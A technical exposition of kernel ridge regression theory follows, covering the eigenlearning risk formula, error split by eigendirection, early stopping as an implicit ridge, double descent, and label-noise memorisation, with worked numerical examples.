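Simon and colleagues derive the formula using only linear algebra and the conservation law. They begin without ridge or noise and assume that the entries of Φ are independent standard Gaussians. Flipping the sign of one eigenfunction leaves this distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of its off-diagonal entries in the transfer matrix T, so these entries average to zero. For the diagonal entries, a standard matrix-inverse formula gives T_ii = λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i depends on the training inputs and the eigenvalues of all the other directions. They then argue, without a rigorous proof, that κ_i hardly varies between training sets and hardly changes when one of the many directions is added or removed. All the κ_i are therefore close to a common κ, whose value the conservation law determines. Finally, they restore the ridge, which acts like a small equal increase in every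 eigenvalue, and the noise, which acts like target power in a direction with eigenvalue zero.

The three derivations share the Gaussian-features assumption, so their agreement supports the formula less than agreement among independent derivations would. Simon and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Canatar and colleagues assume that the model's error at a random input is Gaussian because it is a sum of many uncorrelated terms. Bordelon and colleagues' separate averages are accurate only if φᵀGφ is nearly the same for almost every input, as it would be for Gaussian features with many directions contributing. Taken literally, the assumption is false. On the circle, for example, cos θ determines cos 2θ. The formula requires only the weaker claim that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones leaves the risk unchanged. Mathematicians have proved this claim in some high-dimensional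 settings, but it fails in some low-dimensional ones.

The case of a fully trained network, where the ridge δ is zero, is also the hardest to make rigorous. Simon and colleagues note that *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020), by Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues, gives error bounds for an equivalent formula, but that these bounds diverge as the ridge goes to zero.

### Error in a direction and error from a direction

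The risk formula has one term per direction, E₀(1 − L_i)²v_i², and it is natural to read this term as the error of the learned coefficient v̂_i. In fact the average squared error of that coefficient is

E[(v̂_i − v_i)²] = (1 − L_i)² v_i² + L_i² × risk/n.

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which Simon and colleagues and Canatar and colleagues both calculated. Their sum is the error located in direction i, whereas the term in the risk formula is the error caused by the target's power in direction i, whichever directions that error appears in. A direction with no target power causes no error, but the prediction still has error in that direction whenever its eigenvalue and the risk are both positive, because the prediction contains some of φ_i by chance.

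The transfer matrix connects the two quantities. Differentiating T_jj with respect to another direction's eigenvalue λ_i gives exactly −T_ji²/λ_j. The formula for L_j therefore also yields the average squared size of the off-diagonal entries:

E[T_ji²] = E₀ (1 − L_i)² L_j²/n, for j ≠ i.

Multiplying this expression by v_i² gives the error that target power in direction i causes in direction j. When j = i, this is only the variance, and the squared bias (1 − L_i)²v_i² must be added. Summing over all sources i, including the label noise, gives the located error in direction j. Summing over all destinations j gives the caused error for direction i, because 1 + E₀ΣL_j²/n = E₀. So the two splits sum the same table, one by rows and the other by columns. Their totals agree once the located split includes σ² for noise on the test label and the caused split includes E₀σ² for the noise.

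The literature does not always keep them apart. Bordelon and colleagues define the error of a mode as E[(v̂_i − v_i)²], the located error. In their matrices, with D = Λ⁻¹vvᵀΛ⁻¹, this is the average of the i-th diagonal entry of GDG. The total error is the trace of GDG, which equals the trace of DG² because a trace does not change when the matrices rotate in order. The individual diagonal entries do change, however, and Bordelon and colleagues' formula for a single mode uses those of DG². Since GΛ⁻¹ = I − T and the average of G² is diagonal in their approximation, the i-th entry is

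v_i² Σ_j E[(I − T)_ji²],

which is the error that v_i causes in all directions together. Canatar and colleagues likewise define the mode error by location and then give the formula for the caused error, although their supplement contains the correct variance for each direction.

This does not affect the total risk, but it changes what a plot of mode errors means. Bordelon and colleagues remarked that their error for one mode depends on no other target coefficient, and suggested that this was an artefact of their approximation. Under the same approximation, the located error does depend on the other coefficients, through the term L_i² × risk/n. Their test of mode errors on synthetic data would not have shown the difference, because the targets were random combinations of kernel functions, for which the average v_i² is proportional to λ_i². D is then proportional to the identity matrix on average,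 so GDG and DG² have the same diagonal entries and the two splits agree.

The variance formula is inaccurate when one direction holds much of the target's unfitted power. It appears to lack a term, E₀L_i²(1 − L_i)²v_i²/n, in the variance in direction i. Simon and colleagues report that the version by Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues includes this term, and they argue that it should not be there. However, a case with an exact solution suggests that the term is needed. With N equal eigenvalues, Gaussian features and no ridge, T is a projection onto a random n-dimensional subspace, and T_ii has variance 2a(1 − a)/(N + 2), where a = n/N. The formula without the term gives a(1 − a)/N, about half as much. Simon and colleagues' evidence was that their variances add up to the correct total, but this check cannot detect the error, because their formula slightly overestimates the variances in the other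 N − 1 directions, which makes up the difference. The term is negligible for groups of many directions with the power spread among them.

### An example with two blocks of directions

Suppose that a kernel has 10 directions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.01. The target has total power 1, half of it spread evenly over the top block and half over the bottom block. There is no noise and no ridge, and n = 100. The equation for κ becomes

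10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.01 + κ) = 100,

with the solution κ = 0.1. Each direction in the top block then has learnability 10/11 and each in the bottom block 1/11. Together the top block takes about 9 of the 100 units of learnability and the bottom block about 91. The sum of the L_i² is 2000/121, so E₀ = 121/101, or about 1.2, and the risk is

(121/101) × (0.5 × 1/121 + 0.5 × 100/121) = 0.5.

The full table of sources and destinations is as follows.

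| | Caused by top block | Caused by bottom block | Total located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in top block | 0.00454 | 0.04091 | 0.04545 |
| Located in bottom block | 0.00041 | 0.45414 | 0.45455 |
| Total caused | 0.00495 | 0.49505 | 0.50000 |

The error in the top block is about 0.045, but the target's power there causes an error of only 0.005. Nine-tenths of the error in the top ten coefficients comes from the target's power in the bottom block. With so few examples, most of the bottom block's contribution to the labels is indistinguishable from a contribution by the top block, so training fits part of it with the top directions. If the target had no power in the bottom block, the error in the top block would fall to 0.0045 with the same kernel and the same number of examples.

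With n = 500, κ falls to about 0.0104, just above the lower eigenvalue. The learnabilities rise to 0.990 and 0.490, E₀ is almost exactly 2, and the risk is about 0.26. The error in the top block is now 0.0051, and the target's power in that block causes only about 0.0001 of it. The top directions have almost no bias, and nearly all of their remaining error is leakage from the half-learned bottom block.

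The risk at n = 100 is a round number because the power in each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue, with 0.05 in each top direction and 0.0005 in each bottom direction. This is the matched case that the older Gaussian-process theory assumed. Whenever v_i² = cλ_i and there is no noise or ridge, the formula reduces to risk = cnκ. Here c = 0.05, so the risk is 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5 at n = 100 and 0.05 × 500 × 0.0104 = 0.26 at n = 500.

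The two splits also behave differently at large n. With a fixed ridge, κ approaches δ/n, and Bordelon and colleagues found that the error caused by each direction with a positive eigenvalue falls as 1/n². The error located in the same direction approaches risk/n. With noisy labels the risk never falls below σ², so the located error falls only as 1/n.

### Which directions gain from a new example

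Simon and colleagues calculated how an additional example divides its unit of learnability:

dL_i/dn = L_i(1 − L_i) / (Σ_j L_j(1 − L_j) + δ/κ).

New data raise a direction's learnability L_i most when L_i is ½. They add little to a direction that is almost fully learned or to one whose eigenvalue is far below the threshold κ. This is because L_i, plotted against the logarithm of λ_i/κ, follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and is the same for every kernel, target and n. More data lower κ, which moves every direction to the right along this curve.

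In the two-block example at n = 100, the product is 10/11 × 1/11 for both blocks, so each of the 1,010 directions receives 1/1,010 of the next unit. The bottom block as a whole therefore receives about 99% of that unit. At n = 500, a direction in the bottom block gains about 25 times as much as one in the top block.

This is consistent with the usual statement of spectral bias, that directions with large eigenvalues always learn faster, if speed means the relative reduction in error. Bordelon and colleagues proved, within their approximation, that each new training example reduces a direction's contribution to the error by a larger percentage when its eigenvalue is larger. The unlearned fraction 1 − L_i shrinks at the relative rate E₀L_i/n, which increases with the eigenvalue. At n = 100 in the example, one more training example cuts that fraction by 1.1% in the top block and 0.11% in the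 bottom block. The absolute gains are equal because the bottom block's unlearned fraction is ten times as large.

### Power that the kernel cannot represent

A direction with eigenvalue zero has learnability zero for every n, so it contributes E₀v_i² to the risk, the same amount as label noise of variance v_i². The prediction always lacks this component, which accounts for v_i² of the error. The other (E₀ − 1)v_i² arises because the component also changes the training labels, and the kernel fits those changes with other eigenfunctions.

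In the replica derivation, a zero-eigenvalue component is equivalent to noise because its value at a random input is uncorrelated with every eigenfunction that the kernel can use. The calculation replaces these values with Gaussian ones, for which uncorrelated means independent, so the component becomes indistinguishable from noise. The equivalence can fail badly on a structured training set, as it did for Basri and colleagues' evenly spaced samples of cos 3θ, which a few higher frequencies can match exactly.

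The two-block example shows the effect if the half of the target's power in the bottom block is moved to directions with eigenvalue zero. The kernel, κ and E₀ stay the same. The risk rises from 0.60 at n = 100 to 1.00 at n = 500, even though there is no label noise. By n = 500, the 1,000 bottom directions are half-learned and fit the part of the labels that the kernel cannot represent.

Directions with positive eigenvalues much smaller than κ behave similarly. Their target power acts as noise, as Sollich found. Their eigenvalues act as a ridge, because λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is then close to λ_i/κ, which has the same form as δ/κ. In the original example, replacing the bottom block with an explicit ridge of 10 (the sum of its eigenvalues) and label noise of variance 0.5 gives κ = 0.11 and a risk of 0.55 at n = 100. The correct values are 0.1 and 0.5. This built-in ridge partly explains why a kernel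 can interpolate noisy labels without a disastrous test error.

### When more data makes the error worse

Every L_i increases with n, so the bias cannot make the risk rise. Any rise must come from the variance, and this can happen in two ways.

The risk can rise from the very first example. Simon and colleagues noticed this in learning curves that Bordelon and colleagues had published, and traced it to targets with small eigenvalues. A rotation-invariant kernel on the circle shows the mechanism without any approximation. After one noise-free example, the prediction is K(x, x_1)y_1/(K(x_1, x_1) + δ). Write S for the sum of the eigenvalues, which on the circle equals K(x_1, x_1). For the target φ_i, the average risk is then

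1 − 2λ_i/(S + δ) + Σ_j λ_j²/(S + δ)².

The middle term is the benefit from the part of the prediction that matches the target. The last term is the size of the prediction, most of which points in other directions. The risk therefore exceeds 1, the error of predicting zero everywhere, whenever

λ_i < Σ_j λ_j²/(2(S + δ)).

Simon and colleagues obtained the same condition from the average-case formula at small n. For the two-block kernel the threshold is about 0.25, so every direction in the bottom block satisfies the condition. If the target lies entirely in that block, the formula predicts that the risk rises from 1 to about 1.19 near n = 18 and falls back to 1 near n = 94. Until then, predicting zero everywhere would give a lower risk than training on the data.

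The other kind of rise is the peak known as double descent, which requires a finite number of positive eigenvalues or a sharp drop in the spectrum. The simplest case, which Canatar and colleagues solved in full, has N equal eigenvalues and no others. For a target with total power 1 inside these N directions and no ridge, every learnability is n/N as long as n is below N, and the risk is

(1 − n/N) + σ²/(1 − n/N) for n < N, and σ²n/(n − N) for n > N.

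Without noise, the risk falls linearly with n and reaches zero at n = N, but any noise makes it diverge there. For N = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the risk falls from 1.1 with no data to 0.7 at n = 50, climbs back to 1.1 at n = 90, reaches 10 at n = 99 and is down to 0.2 at n = 200. At n = N there are just enough free coefficients to fit every label, including its noise, and doing so gives the coefficients very wrong values. With more examples than coefficients, the fit has to average over the noise. Target power in directions with eigenvalue zero produces the same peak without label noise, as Canatar and colleagues also saw in simulations.

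A ridge makes the peak finite. If the N eigenvalues are each 1/N, the ridge that minimises the risk is δ = σ² for every n, and the learning curve then has no peak. In the numerical example, the risk at n = 100 with this ridge is 0.37. Too large a ridge also removes the peak but slows the learning of the signal.

Canatar and colleagues showed that this process repeats for kernels on high-dimensional spheres. The eigenfunctions of these kernels form large groups with a shared eigenvalue, and each group in turn behaves like the case of N equal eigenvalues. Target power in the groups not yet learned acts as noise, and the sum of their eigenvalues adds to the ridge. Each group can produce one peak, so a learning curve can have several. The noise contribution of a group of N directions is largest at n = N(1 + r), where r is the ridge plus the sum of all smaller eigenvalues, divided by the sum of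 the group's own eigenvalues. For the top block of the example, r = 10/10 = 1, so the formula gives a maximum at n = 20. This is close to the maximum near n = 18 for the target in the bottom block, although the blocks are not far enough apart for the formula to be exact.

### Task-model alignment

The quantities κ, L_i and E₀ depend on the kernel and on n but not on the target. For a given kernel, the only property of a noise-free target that matters is how its power is distributed over the eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues describe this with the cumulative power distribution. With the eigenvalues in decreasing order, it is

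C(m) = Σ_{i≤m} v_i² / Σ_i v_i²,

the share of the target's power in the first m directions. They use it as the measure of task-model alignment. A curve that rises early means that the target consists mostly of functions that the kernel learns from few examples.

If one target's curve is at least as high as another's at every m, its risk per unit of power is no larger at any n. This is because the factor E₀(1 − L_i)² in the caused errors never decreases along the list of directions, so shifting power towards the front of the list never increases their sum. In the two-block example with n = 100, raising the top block's share of the power from 50% to 90% reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.108. Canatar and colleagues used the curves to explain why a kernel needs fewer MNIST images to separate zeros from ones than eights from nines, even though its eigenvalues on the two sets of images are nearly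 the same.

The risk curves of two targets can cross, so which target has the lower risk can depend on n. For example, a target that lies entirely in the bottom block has risk 0.99 at n = 100 and 0.52 at n = 500. A target with half its power in the top block and half in directions with eigenvalue zero has risk 0.60 at n = 100 and 1.00 at n = 500.

The ordering applies only to different targets under the same kernel. Canatar and colleagues caution that comparing two kernels on one target requires their eigenvalues as well as their cumulative power distributions. A kernel whose first n directions hold most of the target's power can still do badly on noisy labels if its eigenvalues drop so sharply after the n-th that E₀ becomes large.

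## The error in each direction during training

The average-case formula describes kernel ridge regression. Stopping at time t acts roughly like a ridge of n/t, so the same formula also approximates the error in each direction throughout training.

### Stopping time as a ridge

Gradient flow and ridge regression both act separately on each eigenvector of the Gram matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, gradient flow fits a fraction 1 − exp(−ts/n) of the labels' component by time t, while ridge regression fits s/(s + δ). With δ = n/t and z = ts/n, the two fractions are

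1 − exp(−z) for gradient flow, and z/(1 + z) for ridge regression.

Both are close to z when z is small, and both approach 1 when z is large. In between, gradient flow fits more, with 0.63 against 0.50 at z = 1. The difference peaks at about 0.20 near z = 2.5.

Ridge regression resembles gradient flow stopped early because its prediction at every input exactly equals the average prediction of gradient flow over random stopping times t, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean n/δ. The average of exp(−ts/n) over these times is δ/(s + δ), so the average fraction fitted is s/(s + δ), the same as in ridge regression.

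Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with δ = n/t, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every t. The bound comes from comparing the fractions that the two methods fit. Gradient flow never leaves more of the signal unfitted than ridge regression does, because exp(−z) is at most 1/(1 + z). It can fit more of the noise, but at most 1.30 times the fraction that ridge regression fits, and squaring 1.30 gives 1.69.

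The bound holds for any training inputs if the risk is the error at those inputs or the error in the model's weights. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over targets whose weights are random with equal variance. The average power of such a target in each eigendirection is proportional to the eigenvalue, which is the matched case of the previous section. If gradient flow also uses its best stopping time and ridge its best penalty, the average risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. It cannot be lower than that of ridge because ridge with the best penalty is already optimal for matched targets when the target and the noise are Gaussian.

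No single ridge reproduces gradient flow exactly. Ali and colleagues showed that stopping at time t is equivalent to ridge regression with a separate ridge for each Gram eigenvector, equal to

s/(exp(ts/n) − 1).

This is close to n/t when s is small and exponentially smaller when s is large. At z = 10, ridge regression leaves 9% of the component unfitted, while gradient flow leaves less than 0.005%.

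This difference matters a great deal for some targets. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the excess risk (the risk above the noise level) of gradient descent and ridge regression, with the stopping time inversely proportional to the ridge. On every problem that meets their conditions, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant multiple of that of ridge regression, but on some problems ridge regression is worse by a power of n, even with the best possible ridge. Their proof assumes that the rescaled features are independent and have light tails, a condition similar to the Gaussian-features assumption. The ridge formula is therefore a fair guide to the shape of a training curve, but it overstates the error that remains late in training along directions with large eigenvalues.

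### Limited by time, then by data

Setting δ = n/t in the equation for κ and dividing by n gives

(1/n) Σ_i L_i + 1/(tκ) = 1.

Early in training the learnabilities add up to much less than n, so κ ≈ 1/t. Simon and colleagues derived the bounds 1/t ≤ κ ≤ 1/t + Σλ_i/n, which confirm this. The learnability of direction i is then about λ_i t/(1 + λ_i t), the ridge counterpart of the fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) that gradient flow learns from unlimited data. This expression does not depend on n, so more data would hardly change the error at this stage.

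Late in training, the term 1/(tκ) becomes negligible and κ settles at κ₀, its value for a fully trained network. After that, further training changes little, and only more data can lower κ.

The change from one phase to the other happens around t = 1/κ₀. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1, Simon and colleagues found that at large n

(κ₀/κ)^(1/a) + 1/(tκ) = 1.

When a = 2, κ is 1.1/t at one-hundredth of the changeover time, 2.6κ₀ at the changeover time, and within 2% of κ₀ at a hundred times the changeover time. Since κ₀ falls as n^(−a), doubling the training set quadruples the changeover time in this case.

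The training error follows the same time course. In the average-case theory, it equals the test risk multiplied by 1/(tκ)². The two are therefore nearly equal while training time limits learning, and the training error falls below the test risk once the amount of data becomes the limit.

The two-block example of the previous section, with 10 large eigenvalues and 1,000 small ones, shows both phases. Without label noise, the formula with δ = n/t gives these test risks:

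| Training time | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| t = 10 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| t = 100 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| No stopping | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |

At t = 1, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 reduces the risk only from 0.65 to 0.62. With 100 examples, 1/κ₀ is 10, and by t = 10 the risk is already close to its final value. With 500 examples, 1/κ₀ is about 96. With 5,000, the examples outnumber the directions, so κ₀ is zero and training time remains the limiting factor however long training lasts.

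The error in the top block shifts from mostly squared bias to mostly variance during training. With n = 100, squared bias falls from 0.143 at t = 1 to 0.004 at the end, while variance rises from 0.014 to 0.041. Most of the error in these ten coefficients is at first signal that training has not yet fitted, and by the end is leakage from the bottom block.

### The deep bootstrap

Ordinary image classifiers show the same pattern. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset with an identical network that sees fresh images at every step. The difference between their test errors, called the bootstrap error, was small for many architectures on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. How well a network generalises from a fixed dataset therefore depends largely on how fast it would learn from fresh data. The size of the dataset matters little until the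 network has nearly fitted all of it.

In the kernel regime, training on an endless stream of data corresponds to κ = 1/t. Training on n examples follows the same curve until about t = 1/κ₀ and then levels off. Simon and colleagues proposed that this explains the deep bootstrap and tested it with two parallel experiments.

The first experiment used a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes with cross-entropy loss, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and random crops and flips of the images. The second used kernel ridge regression with the NTK of a fully connected network with four hidden layers to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. Here n/δ took the place of training time. In both experiments, the error curves for all training-set sizes overlapped at first. The training and test curves for each size then left the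 common curve at roughly the same time, with smaller training sets leaving first. For the kernel, the theory matched the measured errors closely, and t = 1/κ₀ correctly marked the changeover for each n.

The kernel half of this comparison is a quantitative test of the formula. The ResNet half shows only a similar shape, since the two experiments differ in the data, the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, and Simon and colleagues did not calculate a κ₀ for the ResNet. The neural network might show overlapping curves for a more general reason. Until a network has begun to fit the peculiarities of its training images, a repeated image is about as useful as a new one, whether or not the kernel is fixed. What the kernel theory adds is a formula for when this stops being true. (For gradient flow itself, Ghosh and colleagues proved a version with three stages, for inputs on a high-dimensional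 sphere.)

### One equation for each direction

The calculations so far replace gradient flow with ridge regression. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, followed the training process itself. Write u_i = v_i − v̂_i for the part of coefficient i that training has not yet learned. On any particular training set, the equations for the u_i are all coupled, because the eigenfunctions overlap on a finite sample. Kramp and colleagues averaged over training sets and showed that, with very many directions, each u_i follows an equation of its own. Without a ridge, it has the form

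du_i/dt = −λ_i ∫₀ᵗ M(t − s) u_i(s) ds + ξ_i(t).

The function M is a memory term that is the same for every direction, and ξ_i is random noise. The noises in different directions are independent but have the same statistical form. The other directions affect direction i only through M and this form.

With unlimited data, M acts only at the present moment and the noise vanishes, so the equation reduces to du_i/dt = −λ_i u_i. With finite data, M also has a negative delayed part, which weakens the pull towards the target as training goes on. This happens because the directions overlap, so other eigenfunctions fit some of the labels' component that comes from φ_i and leave a smaller residual to drive learning along φ_i. If the kernel has more directions than examples, the delayed part eventually cancels the pull, and learning along direction i stops, on average, at L_i v_i, short of the full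 coefficient.

The noise ξ_i comes mainly from the same overlap. Its amplitude is λ_i times a factor that is the same for all directions and depends on the total test error up to that time. A direction therefore picks up random errors as long as any other direction remains unlearned. This effect is the variance L_i² × risk/n from the previous section, which the equation reproduces at the end of training.

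Averaging the mean of u_i over exponentially distributed stopping times gives exactly (1 − L_i)v_i, with the κ of the corresponding ridge, so M contains the same information as the values of κ for all possible ridges. Kramp and colleagues also confirmed that, without training noise, their late-time limit agrees with the formula of Canatar and colleagues. They derived the limit by averaging a generating function for whole training trajectories instead of using the replica method. But they too assumed Gaussian features, so the agreement gives no new support for that assumption.

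### The best time to stop

As training proceeds, κ falls, so every squared bias (1 − L_i)²v_i² shrinks. The overfitting factor E₀ grows at the same time and raises the variance. The test risk is lowest when the two changes balance.

For a matched target, with v_i² = cλ_i, the balance has a simple form. The best ridge is σ²/c, as follows from a result that Ali and colleagues give for linear regression, and it does not depend on the eigenvalues or on n. The corresponding stopping time is

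t ≈ cn/σ².

The best stopping time is earlier with more noise and later with more data. Without noise, it is best never to stop. In the two-block example c is 0.05, so with label noise of variance 0.5 and n = 100, the best stopping time is t = 10. The formula gives a risk of 1.16 at t = 1, 1.07 at t = 10 and 1.10 after unlimited training, so stopping at t = 10 lowers the risk by only 0.03 compared with never stopping.

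Kramp and colleagues studied a different source of randomness. Their labels have no noise, but each weight receives small random kicks during training, as a stand-in for the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The parameter β sets their size: a larger β means weaker kicks. In their simulations with 100 examples and 100 directions, the bias fell steadily and did not depend on β, while the variance accumulated and eventually pushed the test error back up. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−a) and a matched target, they derived the best stopping time

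t* = (nβ/2)(1 − 1/a).

Their own formula has no factor n, and they describe the best time as independent of the amount of data. The difference is in the units of time, because their loss is a sum over the training examples. When the loss is an average, the same amount of training takes n times as long. With either loss, the best time is inversely proportional to the noise. The derivation simplifies the problem by replacing M with its form for unlimited data, but simulations with a = 3/2 agreed with the result. Adding a ridge limited the late rise in the error and hardly changed the position or depth of the minimum.

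These formulas require the noise level and the target's power, which are unknown in practice. The usual remedy is to hold back some data and stop training when the error on it begins to rise. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, gave a stopping rule for kernel gradient descent that needs no held-back data, and proved that the rule reaches the best possible rate for several classes of kernel.

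Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, proposed another such rule that uses the Gram eigenvectors directly. It multiplies the initial label residual along each eigenvector by the residual along that eigenvector at time t, and stops training when these products are no longer correlated with the eigenvalues. A positive correlation means that directions with large eigenvalues still contain unfitted signal, while a negative one means that the remaining residual lies mostly along directions with small eigenvalues, where noise makes up more of it. In simulations and on protein data from the UK Biobank health study, this rule predicted about as accurately as choosing the stopping time with held-out data.

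### Noisy labels and a threshold in the kernel

Early stopping does not always help when labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found a setting in which a single property of the kernel determines whether it helps.

The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. A rule labels each input x as 1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x, where w is a hidden vector. Each training label follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise set by a fair coin toss. The model is trained by gradient flow on squared loss with a fixed kernel, but its test error is the fraction of new inputs on which the sign of its prediction disagrees with the rule. The memorisation error is the fraction of randomly labelled training examples that the model still gets wrong. The results hold in the limit where n and d go to infinity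 in a fixed ratio.

The kernel is a smooth function g of the overlap x · x′/d. Two different inputs in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so only the constant and linear terms of g matter for them. An input's overlap with itself is 1, however, and there all the higher terms contribute. Apart from a constant that has no effect in the limit, the Gram matrix is therefore

K ≈ μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I, with μ₁² = g′(0) and μ⋆² = g(1) − g(0) − g′(0),

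where the rows of X are the training inputs. The linear part learns the rule. The remainder μ⋆² I contributes nothing to predictions at new inputs, but it allows the kernel to fit any set of training labels.

The linear part has d eigendirections with the same eigenvalue. The remainder comes from many more directions, whose eigenvalues are too small for those directions to be learned from n examples. As in the two-block example, the sum of these small eigenvalues acts as a ridge, here μ⋆². The fully trained kernel predictor therefore fits every training label exactly, but at new inputs it predicts like linear regression with ridge μ⋆².

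Early stopping can only add to this regularisation, so it helps only if the built-in ridge is too small. The formula for matched targets gives the size it should have. The correlation between a label and the linear rule is ρ = (1 − ε)√(2/π), which leaves variance 1 − ρ² that acts as noise. (Part of this comes from the coin tosses and part from the fact that a linear function cannot reproduce a sign.) The hidden vector has no preferred direction, so the target is matched, with c = ρ²/μ₁². The best ridge is therefore μ₁²(1 − ρ²)/ρ², and it exceeds the built-in ridge when

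μ₁/μ⋆ > ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved this same boundary by following the whole training trajectory. They express the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ as the tangent of a "kernel angle" γ. The boundary depends only on ε, not on n/d or the scale of a random initial function. The critical ratio is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%, so noisier labels make stopping early useful for more kernels.

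Above the critical ratio, the test error reaches a minimum at a finite time and then rises as the kernel fits the random labels. Below it, the error falls until interpolation, but the built-in ridge is too large, so the final error is higher than another kernel could achieve. At the critical ratio, interpolation gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any training time, even though the model then fits every random label exactly.

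For a Gaussian kernel exp(−η(1 − x · x′/d)) with 10% random labels, the critical point is at about η = 1.2. Kernels wider than this (smaller η) need early stopping, while narrower ones do not. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová simulated the full Gaussian kernel in up to 4,000 dimensions, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves.

For a kernel with γ = π/5, or μ₁/μ⋆ = 0.73, early stopping helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, but the plotted gains are only a few tenths of a percentage point. Above the critical ratio, an explicit ridge in the model can make up the exact shortfall in the built-in one and reach the lowest possible error. Gradient flow stopped at its best time always has a slightly higher error, because it regularises the directions in different proportions.

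### Deep networks on partly random labels

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová developed this theory to explain an experiment on CIFAR-10. Their training set had 7,000 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They measured the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs while tracking how many of the automobiles the network had memorised. The models ranged from a convolutional network with fixed random filters, in which only the output layer trained, to residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each model had three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per training image. They trained the fully trainable networks for 1,500 epochs on squared loss, using about 30 random seeds for each.

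As the usual account of overfitting predicts, the test error of the network with fixed filters and of the smaller or shallower trainable networks fell, then rose as they memorised the randomly labelled automobiles. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no such rise. They reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels, and further training barely raised it.

The result held with cross-entropy loss, image augmentation and a decaying learning rate, and with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images. It also held when up to 80% of the labels were random, although the test error was then much worse. When the random labels were on images of cats and dogs instead of automobiles, some of the networks trained on squared loss still had a visible gap between their best and final test errors, though it was smaller than the shallow network's.

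A fixed kernel can reproduce both kinds of behaviour. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ran gradient flow with Gaussian kernels of several widths on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, about a fifth of which were automobiles with random labels. At some widths the test error rose late in training, and at others it hardly rose. The final errors differed substantially between widths, and a kernel that did not need early stopping was not necessarily the most accurate.

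The theory shows that harmless memorisation is possible, but not why deep networks achieve it. It takes the balance between the linear part and the remainder as given, whereas a deep network changes its features during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training produces a favourable balance, and whether depth, size or the learned features are responsible. The absence of a late rise does not show that the networks are near the critical point, since no kernel below the critical ratio has a late rise. The networks had also not reached interpolation, where the theory places the optimum. They classified all the random labels correctly, but their squared loss was still falling after 1,500 epochs.

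The threshold also depends on the rule having no preferred direction relative to the inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová extended it to inputs that vary more in some directions than others, provided the rule is unrelated to those directions. Real image tasks usually violate this condition, because much of the target's power lies along the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. Such alignment can move the threshold, and no formula yet predicts its new position. Existing theories of networks that do learn features do not provide one either. They cover shallow networks, and in the regimes analysed so far they predict that fitting the noisy labels eventually increases the test error.

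## Theorems for inputs of high dimension

The average-case formula and the training curves derived from it depend on the Gaussian-features assumption. For high-dimensional inputs, mathematicians have proved much of what follows from it. Most proofs use inputs spread evenly over a sphere, because symmetry then determines the eigenfunctions and only the eigenvalues depend on the kernel.

### Spherical harmonics

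Let the inputs be uniform on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and let the kernel depend only on the overlap x · x′/d, as the NTK of a fully connected network does on this sphere. The eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which generalise the sines and cosines on the circle. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k on the sphere that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The coordinates x_i have degree 1, and products x_i x_j with i ≠ j and differences of squares such as x_1² − x_2² have degree 2. Rotating the sphere turns a harmonic into another of the same degree and leaves the kernel unchanged, so all harmonics of degree k share one eigenvalue, λ_k.

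The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

N_k = (2k + d − 2)/k × (k + d − 3)!/((d − 2)! (k − 1)!),

which is roughly d^k/k! when d is large. For d = 100 there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 (4,950 products and 99 independent differences of squares) and 171,600 of degree 3.

These counts limit what a kernel can learn. By the conservation law, the learnabilities of all eigenfunctions add up to at most n. Harmonics of the same degree have the same learnability on average over training sets, so each harmonic of degree k has an average learnability of at most n/N_k. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this limit is 20% for degree 2 and 0.6% for degree 3. If the target is a single harmonic of degree 3 with mean square 1, the expected error is therefore at least 0.99. With 50,000 examples, the limit for degree 3 rises to 29%, and the expected error is at least 0.50.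 These limits hold for any ridge, stopping time and rotation-invariant kernel.

How close a kernel comes to these limits depends on its eigenvalues. The weight of degree k is w_k = N_k λ_k, and the weights sum to K(x, x). Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, showed that if the kernel is a fixed smooth function of the overlap, w_k approaches that function's k-th Taylor coefficient at zero as d grows. Since N_k grows as d^k, λ_k falls as 1/d^k, or by a factor of about d with each degree.

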